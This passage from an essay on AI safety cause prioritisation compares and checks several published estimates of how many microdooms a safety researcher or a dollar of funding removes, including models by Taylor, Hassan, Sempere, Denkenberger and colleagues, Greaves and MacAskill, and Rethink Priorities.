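Another commenter pointed out that funding and supervision limit how many people can work in the field at once, so a newcomer may displace somebody else, perhaps into much less useful work. This has become more relevant since 2023, because many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants and organisations struggle to find senior people to supervise the juniors they already have. Adding a junior researcher to a full team might add very little, while a good research manager or head of operations could add more than one person's worth. If such a hire allowed an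 organisation to take on four researchers it would otherwise have turned away, the hire would avert about 80 microdooms instead of 16 under the logarithmic model with 1,100 people.

The same commenter warned that some work does harm by raising the risk or wasting the time of people who could be doing something better. In the models, every added person lowers the risk. If a new researcher has a 47% chance of raising the risk by 16 microdooms and a 53% chance of lowering it by the same amount, the expected benefit is just under one microdoom averted. Few people in the field think the odds are that close to even, but an estimate that leaves out harm will be too high.

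### How long the danger lasts

The author liked microdooms as a unit because people who disagree about the number of future lives can still use them to compare projects. A commenter replied that these people may also disagree about how many microdooms a project averts, because the unit measures total existential risk, while a researcher working today mostly affects the risk over the next few years or decades. If two people accept the same estimate of that near-term effect, but one expects the period of heightened danger to be 100 times shorter, that person may think the work averts 100 times as many microdooms.

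Whether the gap is really a factor of 100 depends on how dangerous each period is. If someone lowers the risk in just one of *N* periods, each of which carries a risk *r*, the improvement counts in the long run only if humanity also survives all the others, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). Here is what happens to a cut of 16 microdooms:

| Risk in each period | Dangerous periods | Long-run microdooms averted |
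|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 16 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 4.5% | 100 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.0005 |

The commenter's hundredfold difference arises when the risk is about 4.5% per period. At 1%, the prolonged danger reduces the estimate by less than two-thirds, and at 10% it reduces it to almost nothing. Somebody who thinks AI risk is high and will stay high should therefore assign very little value to work that helps only with the next few systems. Many people in AI safety instead expect one dangerous transition followed by much lower risk, and under that assumption the estimate of 16 microdooms barely changes.

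If the benefits of research last, however, a longer period of danger makes it more valuable. For example, a researcher might help find a training method that lowers the risk by 16 microdooms in each of 100 periods, when each period carries a 1% risk. The total reduction would be about 590 microdooms.

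## Career estimates carried through to lives saved

Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, the 2023 post with the three workforce models, instead counted the 10³⁶ people who, according to Greaves and MacAskill, could eventually live in the Milky Way. By that count, averting one microdoom saves 10³⁰ lives in expectation, and each second of a median researcher's career saves about 10²².

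Three authors have estimated the value of a single career in lives saved, years of life or equivalent donations. Dividing their results by the number of people at stake shows how much risk they think one person removes.

### Taylor's table of opinions

In 2022 Taylor, a doctoral student who wrote algorithms for simulating quantum systems, was considering a move into AI safety and made a table to see how far opinions would have to change before the move stopped looking worthwhile. Each column covers one set of opinions. In the most sceptical column, the field will have plenty of staff, its work will very probably be useless, and humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway. Taylor concluded that only confidence in a combination like that would justify rejecting the career.

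The calculation divides the whole community's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. Taylor put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms a very effective person at most economically useful work) at 20% within 20 years. The table also listed a 10% chance that the community would avert disaster if AI would otherwise have ended up with goals that conflict with ours. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AGI projects would produce AI with such goals without safety work, and that the community has 1,000 people. The risk is then 10%, the community removes one percentage point of it, and each person averts 10 microdooms. With only 100 people, each would avert 100 microdooms. One column of the table used a community size as low as 100, but after a reader listed the organisations already at work, Taylor conceded that this was probably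 unreasonable even as a lower bound.

After a commenter objected that this gives an average effect, Taylor added a correction to the spreadsheet. Each further researcher adds a little less than the one before, and users set the rate of decline by saying what would happen if the field were half the size. If half the field would have a share *s* of the whole field's chance of success, the next person's effect, as a fraction of the average, is

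*2 × ln(1/u) × u² ÷ (1 − u²), where u = (1 − s) ÷ s*

| Chance of success that half the field would keep | Next person's effect, relative to the average | Microdooms, if the average is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 146% | 14.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 10 |
| 60% | 65% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 38% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5 |

The top row describes a field with increasing returns, which another commenter thought quite possible. A researcher a hundred times better than everyone else might have no hope of making AI safe alone, while an organisation of such people might succeed. The commenter doubted that anyone could draw a realistic curve for what extra talent produces.

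The person who raised the objection preferred to assume that each doubling of the field's total effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, and guessed that 5% to 10% per doubling would give answers a bit smaller than Taylor's. The illustration above supports this guess. Counting from its first member, a field of 1,000 has doubled about ten times. At 5% per doubling, the original 10% risk has fallen to 6%, and one more person averts 4.4 microdooms. At 10% per doubling, one more person averts 5.3. The objection is right, but accounting for it only halves the result in this example.

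Taylor also argued that newcomers should expect the average effect rather than the median, because they don't yet know whether they will be among the few who matter most. This reasoning holds for someone drawn at random from the people in the field, but someone deciding whether to apply may well have some idea of where they would rank. A commenter suggested that a record of published research and a place on a top doctoral programme would be good signs.

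Another reader pointed out that the huge totals come largely from the number of people who might live in the future, so they cannot show that AI safety is a better choice than, say, preventing pandemics. Taylor agreed, having compared AI safety only with an ordinary academic career.

### From a life a year to a life every five minutes

In April 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, spent a couple of hours estimating what an hour of safety work is worth. The contributor gave a low and a median estimate, but abandoned a high one that assumed everyone would live until the heat death of the universe.

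| | Low case | Median case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it does | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers sharing the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Years until extinction | 30 | 10 |
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Years of life saved per year of work | About 40 | 1 million |
| Microdooms averted per researcher | 0.01 | 10 |

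The author counted 40 years as one life. In the low case, a researcher saves about one life a year, slightly fewer than the 1.2 a donor could save by giving £3,000 to an effective charity. In the median case, a researcher saves a life every five minutes of working time, and would have to donate £62.5 million a year to do as much good.

The two cases differ by a factor of about 24,000 in years of life saved per year of work. The author's assumptions about population and lifespan account for only a factor of six. The other factor of 4,000 is the difference in how much risk a year of work removes. It is the product of four guesses: the chance of success differs by a factor of 50, the size of the reduction by five, and the headcount and the years of research by four each.

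The calculation has no term for the probability of extinction. The author multiplies the 5% by all the years of life at stake, which is correct only if 5% is an absolute reduction or if extinction is otherwise certain. If the author meant a relative reduction and the risk is 10%, the median researcher averts one microdoom and saves 100,000 years of life a year.

The low case has a smaller error in the other direction. It assumes everyone has exactly 40 years left to live, so each person would lose 10 years if extinction came in 30. Real populations include children, who have more years to lose. If people's remaining years were spread evenly between 0 and 80, the average loss would be 15.6 years, because the youngest would lose up to 50.

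A commenter asked whether most safety researchers work on making products behave well, which may have little to do with extinction. The author suggested that anyone who thought only 200 of the roughly 2,000 people in the field did worthwhile work should adjust the estimate. But the average impact per person doesn't change if the field's total impact stays the same. If 250 of the 2,500 people in the median case avert 100 microdooms each and the rest avert none, a newcomer who can't tell which group they will join still expects to avert 10. To lower that number, the commenter would have to argue that the field as a whole achieves less.

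### One career as a share of a doubling

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* applies the method suggested under Taylor's table to one person. Its author, Hazem Hassan, was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between safety research and starting companies to donate the profits. To get a lower bound, Hassan chose inputs meant to be pessimistic.

Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far cuts the remaining risk by a share *d*. If the total is *Q* researcher-years and one career adds *q*, that career removes

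*1 − (1 − d)^log₂(1 + q/Q) ≈ −log₂(1 − d) × q ÷ Q*

of the risk. With *d* at 5%, the multiplier −log₂(0.95) is 0.074. The published inputs then give:

1. A student who graduates in May 2029 works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives in 2033. Juniors produce less than the average researcher, so this counts as 1.7 researcher-years.
2. The field's total is about 15,000 researcher-years, so the career adds one part in 8,800.
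3. Multiplying by 0.074 gives a relative cut in risk of 8.4 parts in a million.
4. On a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, that is 0.063 microdooms.
5. Only 30% of this would not have happened anyway, which leaves 0.019 microdooms.
6. With 90 billion people at stake, the career saves about 1,700 lives.
7. At $4,000 per life, GiveWell's charities would need $6.8 million to save as many.

Hassan reports $13.6 million, twice as much. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, so the spreadsheet must differ somewhere from the description. A total of 7,500 researcher-years instead of 15,000 would produce the published figure, which corresponds to 3,400 lives and 0.038 microdooms.

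The larger total makes more sense for this student. The field had accumulated roughly 5,000 researcher-years by 2025, and at 21% growth a year it would pass 15,000 around 2031, in the middle of the student's career.

The discount for junior researchers comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of the tenured staff produced about 15% of the output, or 0.30 times the average per person. Hassan applies 0.30 to the first two years, 0.70 to the next two and 0.80 after that. Short careers therefore lose most of their value. The student would contribute about 0.5 researcher-years instead of 1.7 if AGI arrived two years earlier, and nothing if it arrived before graduation.

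Hassan supports the 30% figure by citing the training programme MATS, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hassan takes this as a sign that newcomers are not simply replaceable. It could equally mean that a growing number of people are ready to fill each post, in which case 30% is too high.

The 90 billion people include future generations. Hassan assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future births. Hassan also assumes that an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of being permanent, so half of those births are at stake, along with the 8 billion people now alive. Only the permanent catastrophes are existential, so counting only those would halve the microdooms again. Counting only people alive now would cut the career's estimated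 value to about an eleventh.

The 5% comes from the comment under Taylor's table, whose author had offered 5% to 10% as a supposition. Hassan found no other framework.

### The corrected catastrophe probability

Hassan had credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on public prediction sites. On 18 May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Samotsvety (2022) gives that figure for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The 11 forecasters' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest was four times the calculator's 0.75%. For the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group, the figure was 14%.

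Hassan could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and suspected having failed to double-check it while using an AI model to look for sources. The member also found that the calculator cited a nonexistent Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 for its AGI date. The real forecast is from January 2023, and the member considered it out of date.

The result is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so the first error can be corrected by scaling the published result. The table shows the result after this scaling, with every other input unchanged.

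| Probability of catastrophe | Whose estimate | Microdooms per career | Equivalent donations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in a 2023 study | 0.019 | $2.6 million |
| 0.75% | The calculator's default | 0.038 | $5.1 million |
| 3% | Domain experts in the same study | 0.15 | $20 million |
| 5% | Median of 2,778 AI researchers | 0.25 | $34 million |
| 14% | Samotsvety members new to effective altruism | 0.71 | $95 million |
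| 25% | Samotsvety as a whole | 1.3 | $170 million |

These people were not all forecasting the same event. The superforecasters' figure, for example, is for extinction only.

The donations column also accounts for AGI's effect on the value of a donation. If AGI goes well, it may soon end poverty and disease, so a child saved by a donor today would probably have lived anyway. If it goes badly, the child dies a few years later. Hassan calculates that a donation keeps about 74% of its value, which raises the real cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400. Changing the risk from 0.75% to 25% hardly affects these figures, because a donation loses most of its value whether AGI goes well or badly.

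Hassan left the post unchanged and now endorses it only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member was less critical and thought the other default inputs looked reasonable. The member's separate estimate was close to the corrected calculator's.

### What the donations are a substitute for

The $5.1 million a year comes from a comparison with GiveWell's charities. Hassan chose that comparison to persuade people who care about global health but doubt the risk from AI. One reader took the figure as a reason to do safety research rather than fund it, until another reader pointed out the mistake. Funding an additional researcher costs far less. If $200,000 a year actually adds someone as good as the student, a donor can match the student's work for that amount.

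At that salary and overhead, the careers have these prices:

| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Years worked | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, median case | 10 | 5 | $10 million |
| Hassan, 25% risk | 1.3 | 3.6 | $57 million |
| Hassan, 0.75% risk | 0.038 | 3.6 | $1.9 billion |
| LessWrong, low case | 0.01 | 20 | $40 billion |

With the original 0.75%, the student's career costs more than $1 billion per basis point, the top of Zhang's funding range, even though it does as much good as giving millions of dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. The GiveWell comparison is more favourable because it counts 90 billion people. With the corrected 25%, the career costs less than $100 million per basis point, the bottom of Zhang's range. The inputs as Hassan describes them give half that effect and a cost of about $114 million, slightly above the bottom of the range.

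Someone can reject the career without holding any extreme beliefs, although Hassan argues, much as Taylor did, that doing so requires several overconfident beliefs at once. A person who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, counts only people now alive and thinks that 5% of the work would not have happened anyway arrives at a figure of about $38,000 a year, which a well-paid professional could donate. The figure would be lower if it accounted for the chance that the research does harm, which none of the three estimates includes.

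## Models of what extra money buys

The prices in the last section depend on an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher-year. Other authors start from a budget, estimate how much spending it would reduce the risk, and divide one figure by the other. Sempere's thresholds include two such calculations for existential risk as a whole and one for AI safety research.

### All of the field's money, or all of humanity's effort

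The lower of the two general thresholds, a mean of $5.4 million per basis point, assumes that funders spend everything they have and eliminate all the risk. Sempere estimated that they had $3 billion to $15 billion. The low end assumes that only part of Open Philanthropy's fortune, about $10 billion when he wrote, would go to existential risk, and the high end allows for other funders. He also estimated the risk himself, at 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years.

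This threshold rises as funders get richer. It would be about $34 million per basis point with the $50 billion that people assumed in the 2021 forum thread and a risk near the middle of his range. The threshold falls as the risk rises, because the same money has to cover more basis points. With $10 billion, it is $14 million per basis point at a 7% risk and $3.3 million at a 30% risk. If two funders have equal budgets, the more worried one should therefore set a stricter threshold.

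The upper threshold is the cost of a "mega Manhattan project" that takes a 100% risk down to zero. The logarithmic midpoints of Sempere's ranges are 32 million people paid $63,000 a year for 16 years. That comes to $32 trillion, about a third of one year's world output, or $3.2 billion per basis point. Sempere thinks humanity might spend $1,000 trillion to stop an asteroid that everyone could see coming, which would be $100 billion per basis point. He doesn't expect anything like that coordination against AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

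### A price for AI safety research

Sempere first considered the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark between these two. He rejected it because its returns diminish quickly, its results vary a lot from year to year, and its managers spend only about an hour on each grant. Much of its money went to technical AI safety research anyway, so he priced that directly.

He worked down from an estimate of what the whole community had achieved. He thought he could judge that, but the chance that any one researcher makes the difference was too small for him to have useful intuitions about.

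| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk the community has removed | 0.01% to 2% | Judgement: more than nothing, definitely less than 5% |
| People in the community | 300 to 10,000 | A 2022 count, widened to include relevant work under other names |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | None given |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years | None given |

The price is then

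*cost per basis point = people × yearly cost × years ÷ basis points removed*

The geometric midpoints of the last three ranges give 1,730 people at $102,000 a year for 4.6 years, or about $810 million. At the median price of $27 million per basis point, that would have removed about 0.3 percentage points of risk. In the 2023 workforce models, 350 people reduce risk by ten percentage points, more than thirty times as much.

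A basis point would cost $315,000 if all four inputs took their most favourable values, and $10.5 billion if they took their least favourable. The inputs are unlikely to all take their extreme values together, so the simulation's range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

SoGive suspected that the community had removed more risk than the estimate assumed, and that it had fewer members, who had worked for fewer years. Each of these would lower the estimated cost. SoGive also suspected that each person cost more than assumed, which would raise it. Doubling the risk removed and halving the number of people would lower the median to about $7 million.

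The model leaves out the possibility that the AI safety community has done harm. Sempere takes this seriously because people close to the field helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. He suggests that a donor could stick to research that seems unlikely to backfire, accept some chance of a harmful grant, or decide that AI now gets so much attention that safety work can add little to it. If there were a 20% chance that the field had raised the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected benefit would fall by 40%.

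### Why the mean is $94 billion

The mean of the same simulation is $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median. It's well above the $6.6 billion mean for humanity's maximum effort, so a donor who compared means would conclude that AI safety research fails even the loosest of the three tests.

The trouble comes from dividing by a number that may be almost zero. Here is the price when the field's cost is fixed at $810 million and only the risk removed changes:

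| Risk the field removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 2% | $4.1 million |
| 0.3% | $27 million |
| 0.01% | $810 million |
| One in a million | $81 billion |
| One in a billion | $81 trillion |

The price in this table can't fall below about $4 million, but it has no upper limit. A few draws from the bottom rows are enough to outweigh hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

Multiplying wide ranges normally produces some gap between the mean and the median. If the logarithm of a price follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the price is lognormal and its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median. For the mega Manhattan project, σ is about 1.2, so the mean should be about twice the median, which matches the published figures. If all four inputs to the AI safety benchmark were lognormal, σ would be about 2, the median would be $57 million, and the mean would be about $390 million.

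The published mean of $94 billion is 240 times higher than that, probably because of the shape of one probability distribution. Sempere often models probabilities with a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution fitted to 0.01%–2% closely reproduces his published median, but it puts so much weight near zero that the mean price is mathematically infinite. Any finite mean from a simulation then depends on how close to zero the smallest draws happened to fall, and a second run could give a completely different number. The published standard deviation of $70 trillion is consistent with this explanation. If the simulation had a million draws, a single one could account for about three-quarters of the published mean.

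### The figure a donor should use

A donor with a fixed budget wants to know how much risk the money removes on average, so the figure to average is basis points of risk removed per million dollars. For AI safety research, Sempere gets a mean of 0.136, which converts to $7.4 million per basis point. Draws in which the field achieved almost nothing enter this average as values near zero, rather than as costs of trillions of dollars per basis point. The mean also barely depends on the shape of the input distributions, since four lognormal inputs would give 0.119.

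| Threshold | Mean cost per basis point | Median cost | Cost implied by the mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the field's money | $5.4 million | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
| AI safety research | $94 billion | $27 million | $7.4 million |
| Humanity's maximum effort | $6.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

A donor with $10 million will stop spending at $10 million, so the mean yield is more relevant than the mean cost. At the mean yield, the donor removes 1.4 basis points in expectation. The mean cost is the expected spending of someone committed to removing a whole basis point whatever it costs, and nobody is in that position.

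The median is more cautious and fairly describes a middling case, but it doesn't reflect how high the yield is in the best cases. Whether to give those cases full weight depends on how much a donor trusts the model. About 60% of the expected yield comes from the most favourable tenth of cases, in which a small, low-cost community removed something like one or two percentage points of risk. If Sempere set that end of the range too high, the expected yield is too high as well. Sempere's headline figures are a mean for the lower threshold and a median for the upper one, and neither is comparable with another project's mean yield.

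### AI safety against food without sunlight

David Denkenberger, who works on keeping people fed after global disasters, built a more detailed model with Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two other colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compares AGI safety with research on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and bacteria fed on natural gas. Such foods could be needed after a full-scale nuclear war, because smoke could darken the sky for five to ten years and the world stores only about half a year of food.

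The AGI half of the model adapts earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It has these inputs:

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of AI catastrophes averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
| Researchers eventually added by recruiting one now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
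| Cost of a whole career | $3 million to $10 million | $6 million |

The risk itself is a blend. Two-thirds of the weight goes to a total existential risk of 16% multiplied by AI's share of it, 26%. The other third goes to a direct estimate of 8%. Together they come to about 5.4%. Multiplying the means through gives a price:

1. If 500 more researchers avert 3% of AI catastrophes, each averts 0.006% on average. Under logarithmic returns the first of them does 1.4 times as much, or 0.0084%.
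2. Each recruit leads to 2.3 researchers in the end, which makes 0.019%.
3. On a 5.4% risk, that is about 10 microdooms.
4. At $6 million per career, a basis point costs about $57 million.

Denkenberger and colleagues report a range equivalent to $10 million–$5 billion per basis point. They acknowledge that their third input makes AI safety look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the extra recruits' pay. Including pay for all 2.3 careers would raise the central price to about $130 million.

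These prices apply after the field has spent $3 billion, the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. In 2022 that looked like a cautious assumption, with about $1 billion pledged. Coefficient Giving alone has since committed roughly half of it in three years. If returns are logarithmic and the eventual total is $10 billion, the central price rises to about $190 million.

For resilient foods, the model measures the share of humanity's long-term potential that a project preserves, since a nuclear war might damage the future without ending it. Preserving 1% of that potential counts the same as removing one percentage point of existential risk. Sandberg's inputs were a 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war, plans that stay useful for about 75 years, a 7% loss of potential if the war happens, and a 20% reduction in that loss. These inputs give a benefit of about 52 basis points for $40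 million, or $760,000 per basis point.

A second set of inputs relies partly on a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, four of whom were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the charity that ran the survey and works on these foods. The respondents put the average loss from a nuclear war at 42% of humanity's potential, six times Sandberg's figure. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey is probably biased towards resilient foods.

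### Preparing for a world without electricity

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, had already made the same comparison for a different disaster, a shutdown of power grids across the world that would also stop industry and modern farming. An extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, or a coordinated cyberattack might cause it. The proposed preparations cost $30 million to $50 million. They include 10 large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, placed so that 80% of the world's people live within a day's walk of one, and tested instructions for farming and transport without machines.

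One version of the model takes its inputs from a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other takes them from Sandberg. The table gives each project's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of AGI safety's. In brackets is the probability, under the model, that the project is more cost-effective than AGI safety.

| Money spent on the project | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg | Electricity, poll | Electricity, Sandberg |
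|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) | 5,000 (99%+) | 20 (99%) |
| Average over the whole budget | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| Last dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

The figures in the top row are large mostly because the model assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of a dollar is proportional to one divided by everything spent before it. Donors and volunteers had put less than $1 million into resilient foods and less than $100,000 into preparing for a loss of electricity, so the next dollar looks 25 to 400 times better than the final one, depending on the column. AGI safety gets no such boost because its estimate starts after $3 billion of spending. The same rule implies that AGI safety's own millionth dollar removed risk at about $19,000 per basis point, which is hard to believe. Denkenberger and colleagues do have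 a concrete reason to expect cheap early gains, because just telling governments that such plans exist might save a great many people. But they apply the rule at the very beginning of a field, where Cotton-Barratt, whose argument for logarithmic returns they cite, warned that it can fail. The bottom row is a safer guide for a funder considering paying for the whole project.

In Sandberg's electricity figures, the preparations do a fifth as much good per dollar as AGI safety when averaged over the whole budget, yet the model gives a 76% probability that they're more cost-effective. This is possible because AGI safety has a small chance of being enormously cost-effective, which raises its average. For the published numbers to be consistent, that average must lie above AGI safety's own 95th percentile, so fewer than one in twenty draws account for most of it.

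The same thing probably explains a mismatch in the food model, where the central figures above ($57 million and $760,000) imply a ratio of 75 but the published ratio is 10. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidence figures more robust than the ratios. The confidence figures are less sensitive to extreme draws, but they show only how often one project beats the other, not by how much. A donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible on average still needs the ratio and has to decide whether to believe the extreme draws that produce it.

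The claims of robustness need a similar qualification. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set four to seven of the inputs for electricity to their pessimistic ends at once before AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar in the electricity model. But they did not vary the inputs for AGI safety, and one of these, the share of catastrophes that a doubling of safety work averts, has a hundredfold range by itself.

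### One per cent for a billion dollars

In the simplest funding model, the effect of spending is a single assumption. Greaves and MacAskill found no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, so the pair took 0.1% over the coming century as a figure even a very conservative reader could accept. They then estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. That is a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points (0.1 basis points), or at most $10 billion per basis point.

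The paper doesn't derive the 1% from anything. An earlier draft, quoted in the critical essay *Against longtermism*, assumes a reduction of 0.001% for $1 billion without splitting it into a risk and a share. The later version reaches the same figure by multiplying two new ones. The figure may still be right, but the two factors add little evidence for it if the authors chose them to fit a total they already had.

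Greaves and MacAskill wanted only a lower bound on how much spending reduces risk, which is enough for their argument. Their figure of $10 billion per basis point is far too pessimistic as an estimate of what safety work costs, even by the surveys they cite. If $1 billion still cuts the risk by 1% of its size, a basis point costs $200 million when the risk is 5% and $100 million when it is 10%. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper raises the objection that spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe might seem fanatical. At a 10% risk the chance would be 1 in 1,000, which is much less extreme.

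They also assume that a donation's effect is proportional to its size, so $10,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of what $1 billion does. They accept that returns might increase with scale, in which case a small donation would do less, but consider this less likely because funders tend to pay for the best projects first.

Denkenberger and colleagues make almost the same assumption about money. In their model, doubling the field costs another $3 billion and averts 3% of AI catastrophes, or 1% per billion on average. Yet their central price is $57 million, about 175 times lower than $10 billion. Their higher estimate of the risk, 5.4% instead of 0.1%, accounts for a factor of 54, the extra recruits for 2.3, and the higher value of the first new researcher for 1.4. Most of the difference therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and only a factor of about three comes from disagreement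 about what a billion dollars achieves.

A third version of the 1% comes from an older 80,000 Hours estimate that $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. The estimate probably comes from the organisation's system for scoring the world's problems, which defined "solvability" as the fraction of a problem that doubling direct effort would solve. According to Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, 80,000 Hours gave AI four out of eight points for solvability, expected a doubling of effort to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1%, and put current spending at $9 million.

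The two versions are not equivalent. Going from $9 million to $100 million a year takes about three and a half doublings, which at 1% each would cut the risk by about 3.4%. The scoring system also doesn't specify how long the extra effort has to last. If it must continue for 20 years, and the 1% is a relative cut in a 10% risk, a doubling from $9 million costs $18 million per basis point, while an extra $100 million a year costs $200 million per basis point. Sadoff objected to the whole exercise because "hypothetical catastrophes can only be assigned hypothetical price tags".

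All of these models estimate what a dollar achieves when spent on research, or on a mixture of research and policy work. A commenter on SoGive's *What does good look like for longtermism* thought that efforts to slow AI development were so neglected that they could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point of risk reduction, but gave no calculation. At that price, a $100 million campaign would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, for instance by having a one-in-ten chance of causing a slowdown that lowers it by ten points.

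## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Most of the funding models in the last section assume that safety work always lowers the risk. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, a simulation in which a project can also achieve nothing or make a catastrophe more likely. It runs in a web browser and compares work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. It reports results in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life, saved per $1,000.

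### How the model simulates a project

The user enters a range for each uncertain input instead of a single number. The model draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges and builds one possible history from each set:

1. Chance decides whether the project has any effect on the risk.
2. If it does, chance decides whether it lowers the risk or raises it.
3. Chance then decides whether a catastrophe happens in the next few decades, with the project and without it.
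4. The model counts the years of human life that the project gained or lost up to a chosen horizon. By default this is the year 3023, and the population stays within what the Earth can support.

The model averages the project's value over all the histories and compares that average with the project's cost. In nearly all the histories, the project gains nothing because it had no effect, no catastrophe was coming, or one happened anyway. The model assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades, so its value comes from helping humanity survive that period.

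Two of the ready-made projects aim to prevent AI misalignment, in which AI systems end up with goals that conflict with ours. The second and third rows below follow from a 70:30 split between help and harm.

| Default setting | Small project | Megaproject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Chance of helping | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Chance of backfiring | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Harm if it backfires, relative to the benefit if it helps | 30% | 30% |

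The megaproject costs at least $8 billion, and one commenter thought that much money should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that money can solve the technical problems only if they are neither too hard nor so easy that somebody would solve them anyway. Even then, getting developers to adopt the solutions would be a daunting political task. It is still odd that the larger project is more likely to do nothing, and a team member agreed when a reader pointed this out.

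The small project is described as reducing absolute risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055, or 1 to 55 microdooms. A simplified example assumes that, when the project helps, it reduces risk by the geometric midpoint of that range, 7.4 microdooms. It also assumes that the project costs $10 million (an invented figure), that 8 billion people are alive at any time, and that humanity would otherwise last until the horizon.

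1. A 2.52% chance of removing 7.4 microdooms is worth 0.187 microdooms.
2. A 1.08% chance of adding 30% as much, or 2.2 microdooms, takes away 0.024.
3. The expected reduction is 0.163 microdooms, at about $6 billion per basis point.
4. Extinction would cost 8 billion people × 1,000 years, or 8 trillion years of life. The project therefore saves 1.3 million years in expectation, or 130 per $1,000.

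Backfiring removes only an eighth of the benefit here, while the chance of no effect divides the result by 28. If the published range of 1 to 55 microdooms already allows for failure, the same project costs only about $135 million per basis point. The description doesn't make clear whether the range allows for failure, which matters to anyone quoting the defaults.

### Why the average can change sign

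In this example, the project prevents extinction in about one history out of 5.4 million, so only about one in 36 runs of 150,000 histories would include such a case. Leaving smaller catastrophes aside, most runs would therefore show no benefit, and the few that did would overstate it by a factor of about 36.

A larger project changes more of the histories, but a long future creates another problem. If the user sets a long enough horizon, the model lets humanity settle other solar systems, spreading at a constant speed in every direction. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of the distance, so a civilisation that expands for ten times as long reaches 1,000 times as many. Rethink Priorities found that the results depend mostly on the speed of expansion and the time until extinction, and that the value of each life makes little difference.

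One history with fast expansion and a very late extinction can therefore outweigh all the others in a run and determine whether the average is positive or negative. On the default settings, histories in which the project prevents extinction outnumber those in which it causes extinction by 0.7 to 0.09. If a single history dominates every run, about one run in nine comes out negative, even though the true average is positive. In practice, the average of 150,000 samples swung between positive and negative, and settled only after billions of samples.

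A reader asked why the model uses sampling when it could calculate the average exactly. Rethink Priorities answered that simulation places fewer limits on what a model can include, and that it was working on more direct methods. A contractor who had helped build the model later wrote code to calculate distributions like the model's numerically, but didn't try to run the model on it because that would have required too much rewriting.

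Running the model with more samples removes only the random error in its results. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes work by Arvo Muñoz Morán, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, on how the value of the future depends on assumptions about risk and growth. If risk is high now but falls sharply later, and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be if risk and value per period stayed constant. A donor who cares about the distant future has to choose between such assumptions before running the model.

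### The next few generations only

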